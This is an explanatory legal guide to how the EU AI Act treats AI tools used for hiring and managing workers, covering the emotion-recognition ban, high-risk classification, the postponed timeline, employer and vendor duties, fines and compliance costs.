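# Does the EU AI Act Ban AI in Hiring?

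## What the AI Act says about AI at work, and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main rules take effect in stages until August 2028. These rules apply to companies that make AI systems and organisations that use them, including employers who use software to sort applications, rank candidates, allocate tasks or monitor staff.

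The Act regulates most AI for hiring and managing people rather than banning it. It bans a few practices, but only the ban on emotion recognition refers to the workplace. Today, an employer in the EU may use a program that ranks CVs. This will still be allowed after 2 December 2027, when the Act's detailed conditions for such programs begin to apply.

### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Act sorts AI by the harm a given use could do, so the same language model can be subject to heavy duties when it scores job applicants and almost none when it corrects the spelling in a staff newsletter. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for companies that have to apply the law, divides AI systems into four classes.

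Prohibited practices are uses of AI that Article 5 forbids, and no certificate or risk assessment can make them lawful. The workplace example is software that infers employees' emotions from biometric data such as face or voice, which the Act allows only for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. The other bans, including those on social scoring and harmful manipulation, apply to employers as they do to everyone else.

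High-risk systems are lawful if their makers and users meet the Act's duties. One way a system can be classed as high-risk is if its use is listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses in eight areas. Point 4 of the annex covers employment. Point 4(a) applies to recruitment and selection, and point 4(b) to the management of workers, including promotion, dismissal, monitoring and the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as its example, and the Commission's *Employment* page adds automated job matching and ranking. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can be exempt from high-risk status if it does not materially influence decisions.

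Some systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, the provider of a careers-page chatbot that answers questions about holidays and office hours must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. If the chatbot also scores applicants' answers, it is a recruitment system, and the high-risk rules apply too.

All other AI systems, such as a spam filter on the personnel department's mailbox, fall into the class of minimal or no risk. The European Commission puts them at 85% of all AI systems, an estimate from the time of the original proposal. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems of every class, including this one, to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them, although since July 2026 it no longer demands a "sufficient" level. The Commission's description of minimal-risk systems as free of any requirements is therefore slightly too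 generous.

### Why "high-risk" amounts to a permission

The Act allows AI systems it labels "high-risk", subject to conditions, as its structure shows. In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Article 1 lists "prohibitions of certain AI practices" and "specific requirements for high-risk AI systems" as separate items. Article 3 then defines a conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements), a CE marking by which the provider declares that it does, and instructions for the organisation that will use it. If lawmakers had wanted to ban CV-ranking software, they would have had no reason to write a procedure for checking it before sale, or to put duties on the employer who runs it.

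The same is true under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026. According to datalawgy's summary in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the classification "does not prohibit the use of such systems" but subjects them to requirements.

Once the conditions apply, a provider may not put a product on the EU market if it cannot meet them, so individual products may well disappear. But each would be excluded for its own defects, and a competitor's tool for the same job remains lawful if it meets the conditions.

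Employment is on the list because these systems can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and workers' rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*. The European Commission adds that they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. These are reasons to inspect a tool before and during its use, but the lawmakers evidently did not think them strong enough for a ban.

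### Who has to comply

The Act divides most of the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. For example, a software company that sells a CV ranker is a provider, while a supermarket chain that uses the ranker to fill vacancies is a deployer, as is a recruitment agency that runs it for clients.

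An employer can be both a deployer and a provider. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters and runs it under the bank's name is also a provider and has a provider's heavier duties.

The Act covers companies outside the EU in two situations. A provider is covered if it places its system on the EU market, and both providers and deployers are covered if the system's output "is used in the Union". The European Commission's *Recital 22* page explains the second rule with an outsourcing case, which can be adapted to hiring. For example, a French employer might send its applications to a contractor outside the EU, which ranks them there with AI software and returns only the shortlist. The Act applies even though nobody sold or ran the software in the EU, because otherwise employers could avoid it by contracting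 the work out.

The law firm Faegre Drinker gives the broader example of a US or UK company that uses an AI recruitment tool to assess candidates based in the EU, and concludes that the company "may be directly subject" to the rules. The "may" matters because, under Article 2, whether the rules apply depends on where the tool's output is used, and a candidate's address does not settle that. The rules fairly clearly apply when a New York firm ranks applicants for its Lisbon office, but the wording is arguable when the firm ranks a Lisbon resident for a job in New York and only managers there see the ranking.

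### The dates

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules for employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Much of the confusion about timing arises because the amendment took effect only six days before the old deadline.

| Date | Event | Meaning for employers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | No duties yet |
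| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, definitions and AI literacy duty apply | Emotion recognition at work becomes unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on governance and penalties apply | Member states must name their authorities |
| 24 July 2026 | Official Journal publishes the Digital Omnibus on AI | None until it enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force | High-risk duties postponed, literacy duty softened |
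| 2 August 2026 | General date of application | Transparency duties and enforcement begin; original date for hiring tools |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material apply | No specific link to hiring |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems apply | Duties for recruitment and worker-management tools begin |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products apply | Little bearing on hiring |
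| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Public employers lose the exemption for older tools |

The most important date here, 2 December 2027, appears in the amended Article 113, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same date. The timeline says the Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 May 2026, while the Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signing to 8 July. This discrepancy has no practical consequence.

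The start was postponed because harmonised standards were not ready and many member states were late in setting up their authorities. Harmonised standards are technical norms, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed making the new start depend on its own finding that the standards were available. The Parliament and the Council refused and wrote fixed dates into the text, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

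On 28 August 2026, *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (The Brussels Times, 2026) still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the hiring duties. Any account that uses that date for recruitment tools describes the law before the amendment.

### What binds an employer now

In December 2026, the AI Act's bans apply, but its high-risk duties for hiring tools do not. The Omnibus did not suspend anything that already applied, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) stresses. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026).

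How quickly a breach would have consequences depends on the country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written around the time the Omnibus took effect, reports that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. This affects the odds of an investigation, but prohibited practices are still unlawful in those countries.

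Other laws apply to hiring tools during the wait until December 2027. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves EU data protection law in place, including GDPR Article 22, which limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. That rule already applies to a company that lets software reject applicants with no human involvement. Under Article 2(11), member states may also keep or pass laws that protect workers from their employers' use of AI more than the Act does, and may allow collective agreements that do the same. A tool that the Act permits can therefore still be unlawful in a particular country or under a particular agreement.

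### Tools already on the market

Some hiring tools may never come under the high-risk rules. Article 111(2), as the Omnibus amended it, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the rules' starting date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The date for recruitment and worker-management tools is 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick reads the provision the same way in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

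The exemption applies to the product, not to each individual sale. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, once a provider has lawfully marketed one unit before the deadline, it may keep supplying the same type and model afterwards without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. An employer that buys its first CV ranker in 2029 could therefore receive one that is exempt. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so it would lift the employer's high-risk duties as well as the provider's. This gives vendors an incentive to get a first unit onto the EU market before December 2027.

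The exemption does not cover the bans in Article 5, which apply to every system, however old. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a city council that screens applicants with an old tool cannot rely on the exemption after that date. Software is also often updated, and a system loses the exemption if it undergoes "significant changes in their designs", the wording in the Official Journal of the European Union. Orrick renders this as "substantially modified", a similar term that the Act defines separately. Neither the amended article nor recital 39 makes clear whether retraining a ranking model on fresh data counts. An employer who plans to rely on the exemption should ask the vendor for the date of the first EU sale and a record of design changes since the deadline.

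The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Commission's website don't fully match the text in the Official Journal, which is the law. They have the new date for Annex III systems but still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, and 31 December 2030 for public authorities.

### The order of questions

For any particular tool, the questions are best taken in this order:

1. Does Article 5 ban it? This comes first because the bans already apply, to old and new systems alike, and compliance with other rules cannot cure a breach.
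2. If not, is it high-risk? It is if the provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III point 4, unless the Article 6(3) exception applies.
3. What duties follow, for whom and from when? The answer depends on whether the company is provider, deployer or both, on when the first unit reached the EU market, and on whether the system is meant for a public authority. Transparency and literacy duties can apply now, even to a tool that is not high-risk.
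4. What other law applies? Data protection, equal treatment and national employment law all need checking, whatever the answers to the first three questions.

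## How to tell whether a workplace tool is banned

Whether Article 5 bans a workplace tool depends mostly on Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. The ban applies to both the vendor that markets such a system and the employer that uses it.

The provision breaks down into five questions. The ban applies only if the answer to every one is yes.

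1. Is the tool an AI system?
2. Does it identify or infer a person's emotions or intentions?
3. Does it do so from biometric data, such as face, voice or posture?
4. Is that person at work, or applying for work?
5. Is the purpose something other than medicine or safety?

The best help with these questions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. National regulators do rely on them, though. For example, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) bases its overview, *Prohibited practices*, on the guidelines.

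### What each element means

Whether a tool counts as AI is rarely in dispute. The ban applies to an employer that uses a general-purpose AI model to infer emotions, even if the provider never intended that use. A human interviewer can still note that a candidate seemed nervous, however unreliable that impression is.

Recital 18 lists happiness, sadness, anger, excitement, satisfaction and several other emotions, and the European Commission treats the list as open. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture. Software that registers a smile is therefore not emotion recognition unless it concludes from the smile that the person is happy.

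The biometric element comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Recital 18 illustrates the definition with facial expressions, gestures and the voice. Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, uses neither that term nor the word "biometric", but the European Commission reads the biometric limit into it, arguing that the ban should match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The biometric element decides many real cases, but courts do not have to follow the Commission's interpretation.

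Biometric data covers behaviour as well as anatomy, including typing rhythm, gait, eye movements and heartbeat. Unlike the GDPR's definition, the AI Act's does not require that the data be capable of identifying someone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, under recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court did so, many emotion tools would escape the ban. The Commission follows the wording of the Act's definition, which is the safer assumption for a buyer.

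The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban in Article 5(1)(f) to job candidates, although the article does not mention them. The Commission includes "candidates during the selection and hiring process" because the imbalance of power already exists at that stage. It lists emotion recognition during recruitment or a probationary period as prohibited. Trainees, volunteers and self-employed contractors are also covered, and the workplace can be virtual. Recital 44 supports including candidates because it refers to situations related to the workplace, which fits recruitment well. A vendor could argue that the same guidelines require a narrow reading of all the Article 5 bans, since these carry the Act's highest fines, but an employer would be unwise to buy a product on the strength of that argument.

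The medical exception covers only CE-marked medical devices, and the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, not the prevention of theft or fraud. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff remain prohibited. Even where an exception applies, the employer must show that the use is strictly necessary, consider less intrusive means and use the data for no other purpose.

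### Borderline cases

Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) gives the example of an employer that adopts AI interview software to reduce interviewers' bias. The software records and transcribes interviews, and evaluates candidates' faces and voices for enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement. The data are biometric, the candidates count as being in the workplace and the purpose is not medical, so the case depends on whether these scores describe emotions. Enthusiasm is hard to distinguish from excitement, which recital 18 lists as an emotion. Recital 18 does not list confidence, but the European Commission says that nobody may avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The scoring feature is therefore very probably unlawful, whatever the employer's motive.

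The ban doesn't cover the recordings and transcripts, since neither involves inferring an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. An example in the guidelines suggests that it does. Exam software that tracks students' eyes to catch cheating is allowed, but not if the school also uses it to detect anxiety. By the same reasoning, an employer could keep the interview software if the vendor removed the scoring feature.

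Article 5(1)(f) covers only emotion inference from biometric data, so it does not prohibit sentiment analysis of written answers. The guidelines exclude software that infers emotions from the content of a text, such as a program that rates the tone of a cover letter. If the program also analyses how the candidate types, it uses biometric data and the exclusion no longer applies. The guidelines do not discuss transcripts of spoken interviews. Analysing only the words is probably text analysis, but a tool that also uses pitch or loudness from the recording is analysing the candidate's voice, which is biometric data.

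Fatigue detection for drivers is lawful under Article 5(1)(f) because fatigue is not an emotion. A haulage company whose cameras detect only drowsiness therefore does not have to meet the strict conditions of the safety exception. It does have to meet them if the vendor adds a score for irritation or anger. Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* also presents fatigue detection as lawful, but as an example of the safety exception.

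Whether call-centre software is banned depends on whose emotions it infers. An employer may not use voice analysis to track its agents' anger, but it may analyse the customer's voice, for example to help agents with angry callers, because the customer is not at work. The employer must then ensure that the software does not also analyse the agent's voice. In its guidelines, the European Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, if the personnel department never sees the results and they cannot affect the agent's assessment or promotion. This is one of the less secure parts of the guidelines, because Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training.

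Other examples from the guidelines show how the elements work:

| Tool | Banned under Article 5(1)(f)? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| Device that counts a news presenter's smiles | No | It infers no emotion |
| Software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls to prevent conflict | Yes | Preventing conflict is not a medical or safety reason |
| Monitor for boredom among office staff | Yes | No specific danger justifies it |
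| Monitor for stress in people who operate dangerous machines | No, if the employer uses the data only for safety | Safety exception |
| Emotion recognition that assists an autistic employee | No | Medical exception |
| Camera that looks for suspicious customers in a supermarket | No, if it does not track staff | The customers are not at work |

### Why lawmakers banned it, and where critics disagree

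Recital 44 gives three reasons for the ban. The first is that the systems have a weak scientific basis. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is not consistent, so the systems are unreliable and generalise poorly. The second is discrimination. A candidate whose culture or disability makes their expressions unusual could lose marks for something unrelated to the job. The third is the imbalance of power at work, which makes the intrusion worse, since an applicant who wants the job, for example, can hardly refuse to be filmed.

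*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) notes that the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban. But in a joint opinion that the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, the EU's data protection authorities called using AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a general prohibition, with exceptions for uses such as health and research.

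The main criticism of the final text is that it bans inferring emotions only from biometric data. An employer that analyses its employees' chat messages for resentment has the same power over them as one that analyses their voices, and the inference may be no more reliable. The European Commission can answer that the limit keeps the ban consistent with the Act's definition, and that bans with such heavy penalties should be narrow. Text-based tools for scoring candidates or monitoring staff will also usually be regulated as high-risk, but that does not explain why an inference that is unlawful from a voice should be lawful from an email.

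The Future of Privacy Forum also doubts whether the ban covers software that infers intentions, such as a tool that predicts from a video call that an employee is about to resign. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Under the guidelines, however, the prohibition covers "emotions or intentions", and Bundesnetzagentur and the Dutch data protection authority take the same view. The Forum's complaint that nobody has explained whether a mood is an emotion remains valid.

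### Other bans that can catch a hiring tool

Article 5(1)(f) is the only prohibition that mentions the workplace, but other parts of Article 5 can still ban a hiring tool that Article 5(1)(f) does not.

The most relevant ban is on social scoring, under Article 5(1)(c). It covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the source of the data, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, a recruiter's software might rate warehouse applicants on several years of their private social media activity and reject those with low scores. That tool is probably unlawful because the data have no apparent connection with warehouse work. Fisher Phillips' *Top 5 Things Employers Need to Know* also applies the ban to job candidates.

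According to the European Commission, a social scoring tool can still be banned when a human makes the final decision, if the AI output plays a sufficiently important role in it. The Commission's closest example to hiring is a public labour agency that uses a score based partly on marital status and chronic illness to decide who gets employment support. But the Commission also says in its guidelines that specific employee evaluations are not prohibited as such, and scoring an applicant on a relevant work sample is very different from social scoring.

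Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation, meaning AI that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Interview software that guessed a candidate's religion from their face would be banned, as would software that claimed to detect union members by their voices, even if neither inferred emotions. The provision covers only these traits, so it does not ban estimating a candidate's age from a photograph, though doing so could lead to unlawful discrimination.

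Article 5(1)(g) covers only tools that use biometric data, so it doesn't ban a tool that infers union membership from social media posts, though that tool may amount to social scoring. The European Commission allows developers to label lawfully acquired biometric data by ethnic group to stop an algorithm from giving members of that group fewer job interviews.

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) prohibit harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Both apply only if the AI causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so they will seldom affect an ordinary selection tool. Bird & Bird gives the example of AI that pressures financially vulnerable employees into accepting poor contract terms.

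The same firm suggests that profiling job applicants to predict criminal misconduct would breach the ban on crime prediction in Article 5(1)(d), but this is less certain. Under the guidelines, the ban applies to private companies mainly when they act for the police or under a legal duty, and it excludes ordinary business assessments in which crime is only an incidental concern. A test designed solely to predict which applicants will steal is harder to classify.

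### Two common mistakes

A score's name doesn't show whether the tool is banned, because a vendor may say its product measures "engagement" or "confidence" and never use the word "emotion". Bird & Bird treats monitoring employees' facial expressions in meetings to assess engagement as prohibited, but an "engagement" score that only counts completed training modules involves neither emotions nor biometric data. A buyer should ask the vendor which inputs each score uses, what the model learned to predict, and whether the customer can remove the feature.

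Article 5(1)(f) does not prohibit AI that scores a personality questionnaire, such as one that asks candidates whether they like working in groups. The answers are not biometric data, and a lasting trait such as conscientiousness is different from a passing emotion. The case is less clear if software infers personality from a video, particularly if it first interprets expressions as emotions. Lewis Silkin expects most AI systems used at work to fall outside the prohibitions.

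A tool that passes the Article 5 test may still be subject to other duties. The Bundesnetzagentur also explains that a system can be prohibited even if Article 6(3) exempts it from the high-risk class.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented. The commentaries by the Forum, the Bundesnetzagentur and Bird & Bird report no Article 5 case against an employer.

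The nearest precedent is a 2022 GDPR decision against Budapest Bank. The Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had breached the regulation by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not stop employers from analysing customers' emotions, but the decision covered customers too, so a call centre can comply with that article and still breach the GDPR.

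Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority. A rejected candidate who believes software scored their facial expressions can therefore start a case without waiting for an inspection.

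## How to tell whether a tool is high-risk, and what follows

Suppose a retailer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion buys a CV-ranking tool from a software company with a turnover of €2 million. The tool scores each application against the job description and ranks the applicants. The retailer's recruiters interview the top twenty. The tool processes only the text of the applications and infers no emotions, so Article 5 does not ban it. Whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III point 4 and the exception in Article 6(3).

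The most detailed guide to both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's online AI Act Service Desk gives many of the same examples. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft is still the best available evidence of how authorities will classify a hiring tool, although it predates the July amendment of the Act and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

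### What point 4 covers

Point 4(a) covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission treats these uses as examples. On its reading, recruitment starts as early as the search for possible candidates in a database and lasts until the parties conclude a contract. Selection includes choosing freelancers, so point 4(a) also applies to a platform that ranks self-employed people for customers.

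Point 4(b) applies to the working relationship that follows. It covers AI intended for any of these purposes:

- making decisions that affect the terms of the relationship, promotion or termination
- allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour

Failing to promote someone can count as a decision, and so can permanently suspending a courier's platform account. But the decision must be significant, so software that assigns office space or moves a lunch break within a shift does not qualify.

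The Act's wording is "monitor and evaluate", but the European Commission reads the two verbs as alternatives, so a tool that systematically monitors workers without rating them could be high-risk. A vendor might contest that reading in court. The Commission excludes tools that serve only to protect health, safety or company property, or to meet an outside legal duty such as logging financial trades.

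Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The retailer's tool is intended to rank applicants, so it comes under point 4(a).

### Why a human final decision is not enough

A tool can be high-risk even if, as its vendor may point out, it only makes recommendations and a recruiter takes every decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change what a system is for. Human oversight is also one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it would be odd if oversight exempted a tool from that status. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* likewise states that a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even where a recruiter remains formally responsible.

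If 400 people apply to the retailer and the recruiters interview only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 380, even though a person chooses everyone who gets a job. Nobody may have opened the CVs of those 380 applicants.

Human involvement may help a provider qualify for the Article 6(3) exception by showing that the software does only a minor part of the work. Adding a line to the manual that requires human review is not enough on its own.

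### The Article 6(3) exception

A system on the list is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions, provided it does not profile people. The European Commission gives employment examples of each on the Service Desk:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** One example is software that sends applicants a personalised email to acknowledge their application.
- **It improves the result of a completed human activity.** A writing assistant may polish promotion reports after managers have settled the ratings and recommendations.
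- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them.** It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An audit of anonymised hiring records for signs of bias meets this condition.
- **It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.** A program may compile attendance records that employees entered themselves into a monthly report, without flagging anyone.

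The European Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly. Software that scores or ranks applications, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", does more than a procedural task. Software that recommends what to do about a particular person does more than prepare an assessment.

A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or prediction. The retailer's tool estimates from each CV how well the applicant suits the job, so it is profiling and stays high-risk, as will most software that scores individual candidates. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions also loses the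 exception if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The vendor also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting the ranker into a CV reader, a matching module and a sorting module and claiming the exception for each. The European Commission would assess them as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

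The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. Under the draft guidelines, it must put its assessment in writing before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. Providers should check the registration rule against the amended Act. An employer whose vendor claims the exception should ask for the written assessment. If a market surveillance authority disagrees with the provider, it can require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

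### How common tools are classified

The European Commission sorts its examples into three groups:

| Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or shortlisting of candidates | High-risk | Recruiters rely on the ranking to choose |
| Scoring of written or spoken answers | High-risk | The score determines who gets an interview |
| Job adverts targeted at particular social media users | High-risk | Targeting affects who learns of the vacancy |
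| Background checks that give applicants a risk rating | High-risk | The tool profiles applicants |
| Shift allocation by punctuality, declined shifts and ratings | High-risk | Past behaviour affects hours and pay |
| Interview scheduling | Listed but excepted | The task is purely logistical |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Listed but excepted | The tool only confirms a fact |
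| Organising CVs in a searchable database | Listed but excepted | The tool does not assess applicants |
| CV help that a candidate uses | Outside the list | The candidate controls it, and only the candidate sees the advice |
| Adverts for the employer's brand | Outside the list | They concern no specific vacancy |
| Checking job adverts for discriminatory wording | Outside the list | The tool does not select people |
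| Feedback on voluntary training, for the employee only | Outside the list | Managers do not use it to appraise anyone |

A small design change can determine whether a tool is high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, a program that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter chose is exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it selects the qualifications itself. Software that assigns deliveries to the nearest courier is generally outside the high-risk list, but it is high-risk if it favours couriers with high acceptance rates.

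It is less clear when a search tool is high-risk. The CV database in the table is exempt, but a sourcing tool that applies a recruiter's criteria to online profiles and returns a shortlist is high-risk. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with a forklift permit and five years' experience also gets a shortlist. Perhaps the difference is between finding exact matches and judging which people match best, but the examples do not make this clear. The draft also calls the database a "narrow procedural task" while citing the condition for preparatory tasks, an error that may be corrected in the final version.

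### Who does what by 2 December 2027

Suppose the vendor launches a redesigned version of the ranker on 2 December 2027, so that the exemption for older systems does not apply. By then, the two companies must have prepared for these duties:

| Rule | Who | What it involves for the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Vendor | Find out how the ranking could harm applicants, for example by penalising career breaks, and reduce the risk |
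| Article 10, data | Vendor | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Vendor | Prepare a file that shows how the tool complies |
| Article 12, records | Vendor | Build in automatic logging |
| Article 13, information | Vendor | Give the retailer instructions that include the tool's accuracy and known limits |
| Article 14, human oversight | Vendor | Let recruiters understand, disregard and override a score |
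| Article 15, accuracy and security | Vendor | Achieve suitable accuracy and resist manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV |
| Articles 17, 43 and 47 to 49 | Vendor | Set up a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE marking and register the tool |
| Article 26, use | Retailer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the tool, keep logs, and inform workers and candidates |
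| Article 86, explanation | Retailer | Be ready to explain decisions to the people they affect |

For every employment system in point 4 of Annex III, Article 43(2) requires the vendor to carry out an assessment based on internal control. The vendor verifies its own quality management system, checks its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It doesn't need a licence from an authority, and no outside certification body takes part, although one may be necessary for some biometric systems elsewhere in the annex. The vendor must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

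Authorities can investigate later, but the retailer should not rely on the CE marking alone. It should ask how the vendor tested the ranking and whether the test applicants resembled the retailer's own.

Under Article 26, the retailer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. A trainee who isn't allowed to overrule the ranking would not qualify. The retailer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority.

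An employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Under a separate provision, it must also inform anyone the system makes or helps make decisions about, including outside applicants.

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if the decision relied on the tool's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle them to the source code or a new decision.

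Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider, with the vendor's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants could become a provider even though it only meant to be a customer.

### Impact assessments and private employers

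Most private employers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 for a hiring tool. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The retailer is none of these. A private hospital that ranks nurses' applications probably does have to, because the duty depends on the services the organisation provides as well as on what the tool is for.

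The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An accompanying draft notice explains which deployers must carry them out. Once the template is final, those deployers must use it and notify the authority of the results.

### The maximum fines

Article 99 sets a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover for each type of breach. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups.

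| Breach | Fixed sum | Percentage | Maximum for the retailer | Maximum for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties of providers and deployers | €15 million | 3% | €60 million | €60,000 |
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% | €140 million | €140,000 |

The retailer would risk a fine from the first row if it let untrained staff use the ranker, and one from the second row if it switched on a feature that inferred candidates' enthusiasm from their faces. The listed fines are maximums, and the authority must consider matters such as the gravity and duration of the breach.

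The fixed sums matter most to companies that are too large for the gentler rule but have a turnover below €500 million. For example, a company with a thousand staff and a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million (5% of its turnover) for breaching its high-risk duties.

### Does the burden amount to a ban for small vendors?

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large vendors. In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. At the upper end, the total is about 8.5% of the system's value, which is a burden but does not amount to a ban.

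Critics have a better figure in the supporting study for that assessment, which put the cost of a new quality management system at roughly €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For the vendor in the example, the initial cost alone would be 10% to 17% of a year's turnover. A large software company may already have such a system and can spread its cost over many products. All these estimates predate the final Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission, but that range doesn't match the headline figures in the impact assessment and needs to be checked against the original document before anyone relies on it.

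Most harmonised standards are still in development, as the European Parliament notes, and this uncertainty adds to the cost. A small vendor must work out much of what Articles 9 to 15 require by itself or pay an adviser. The exemption for older systems also favours companies that already have a product on the market over later entrants.

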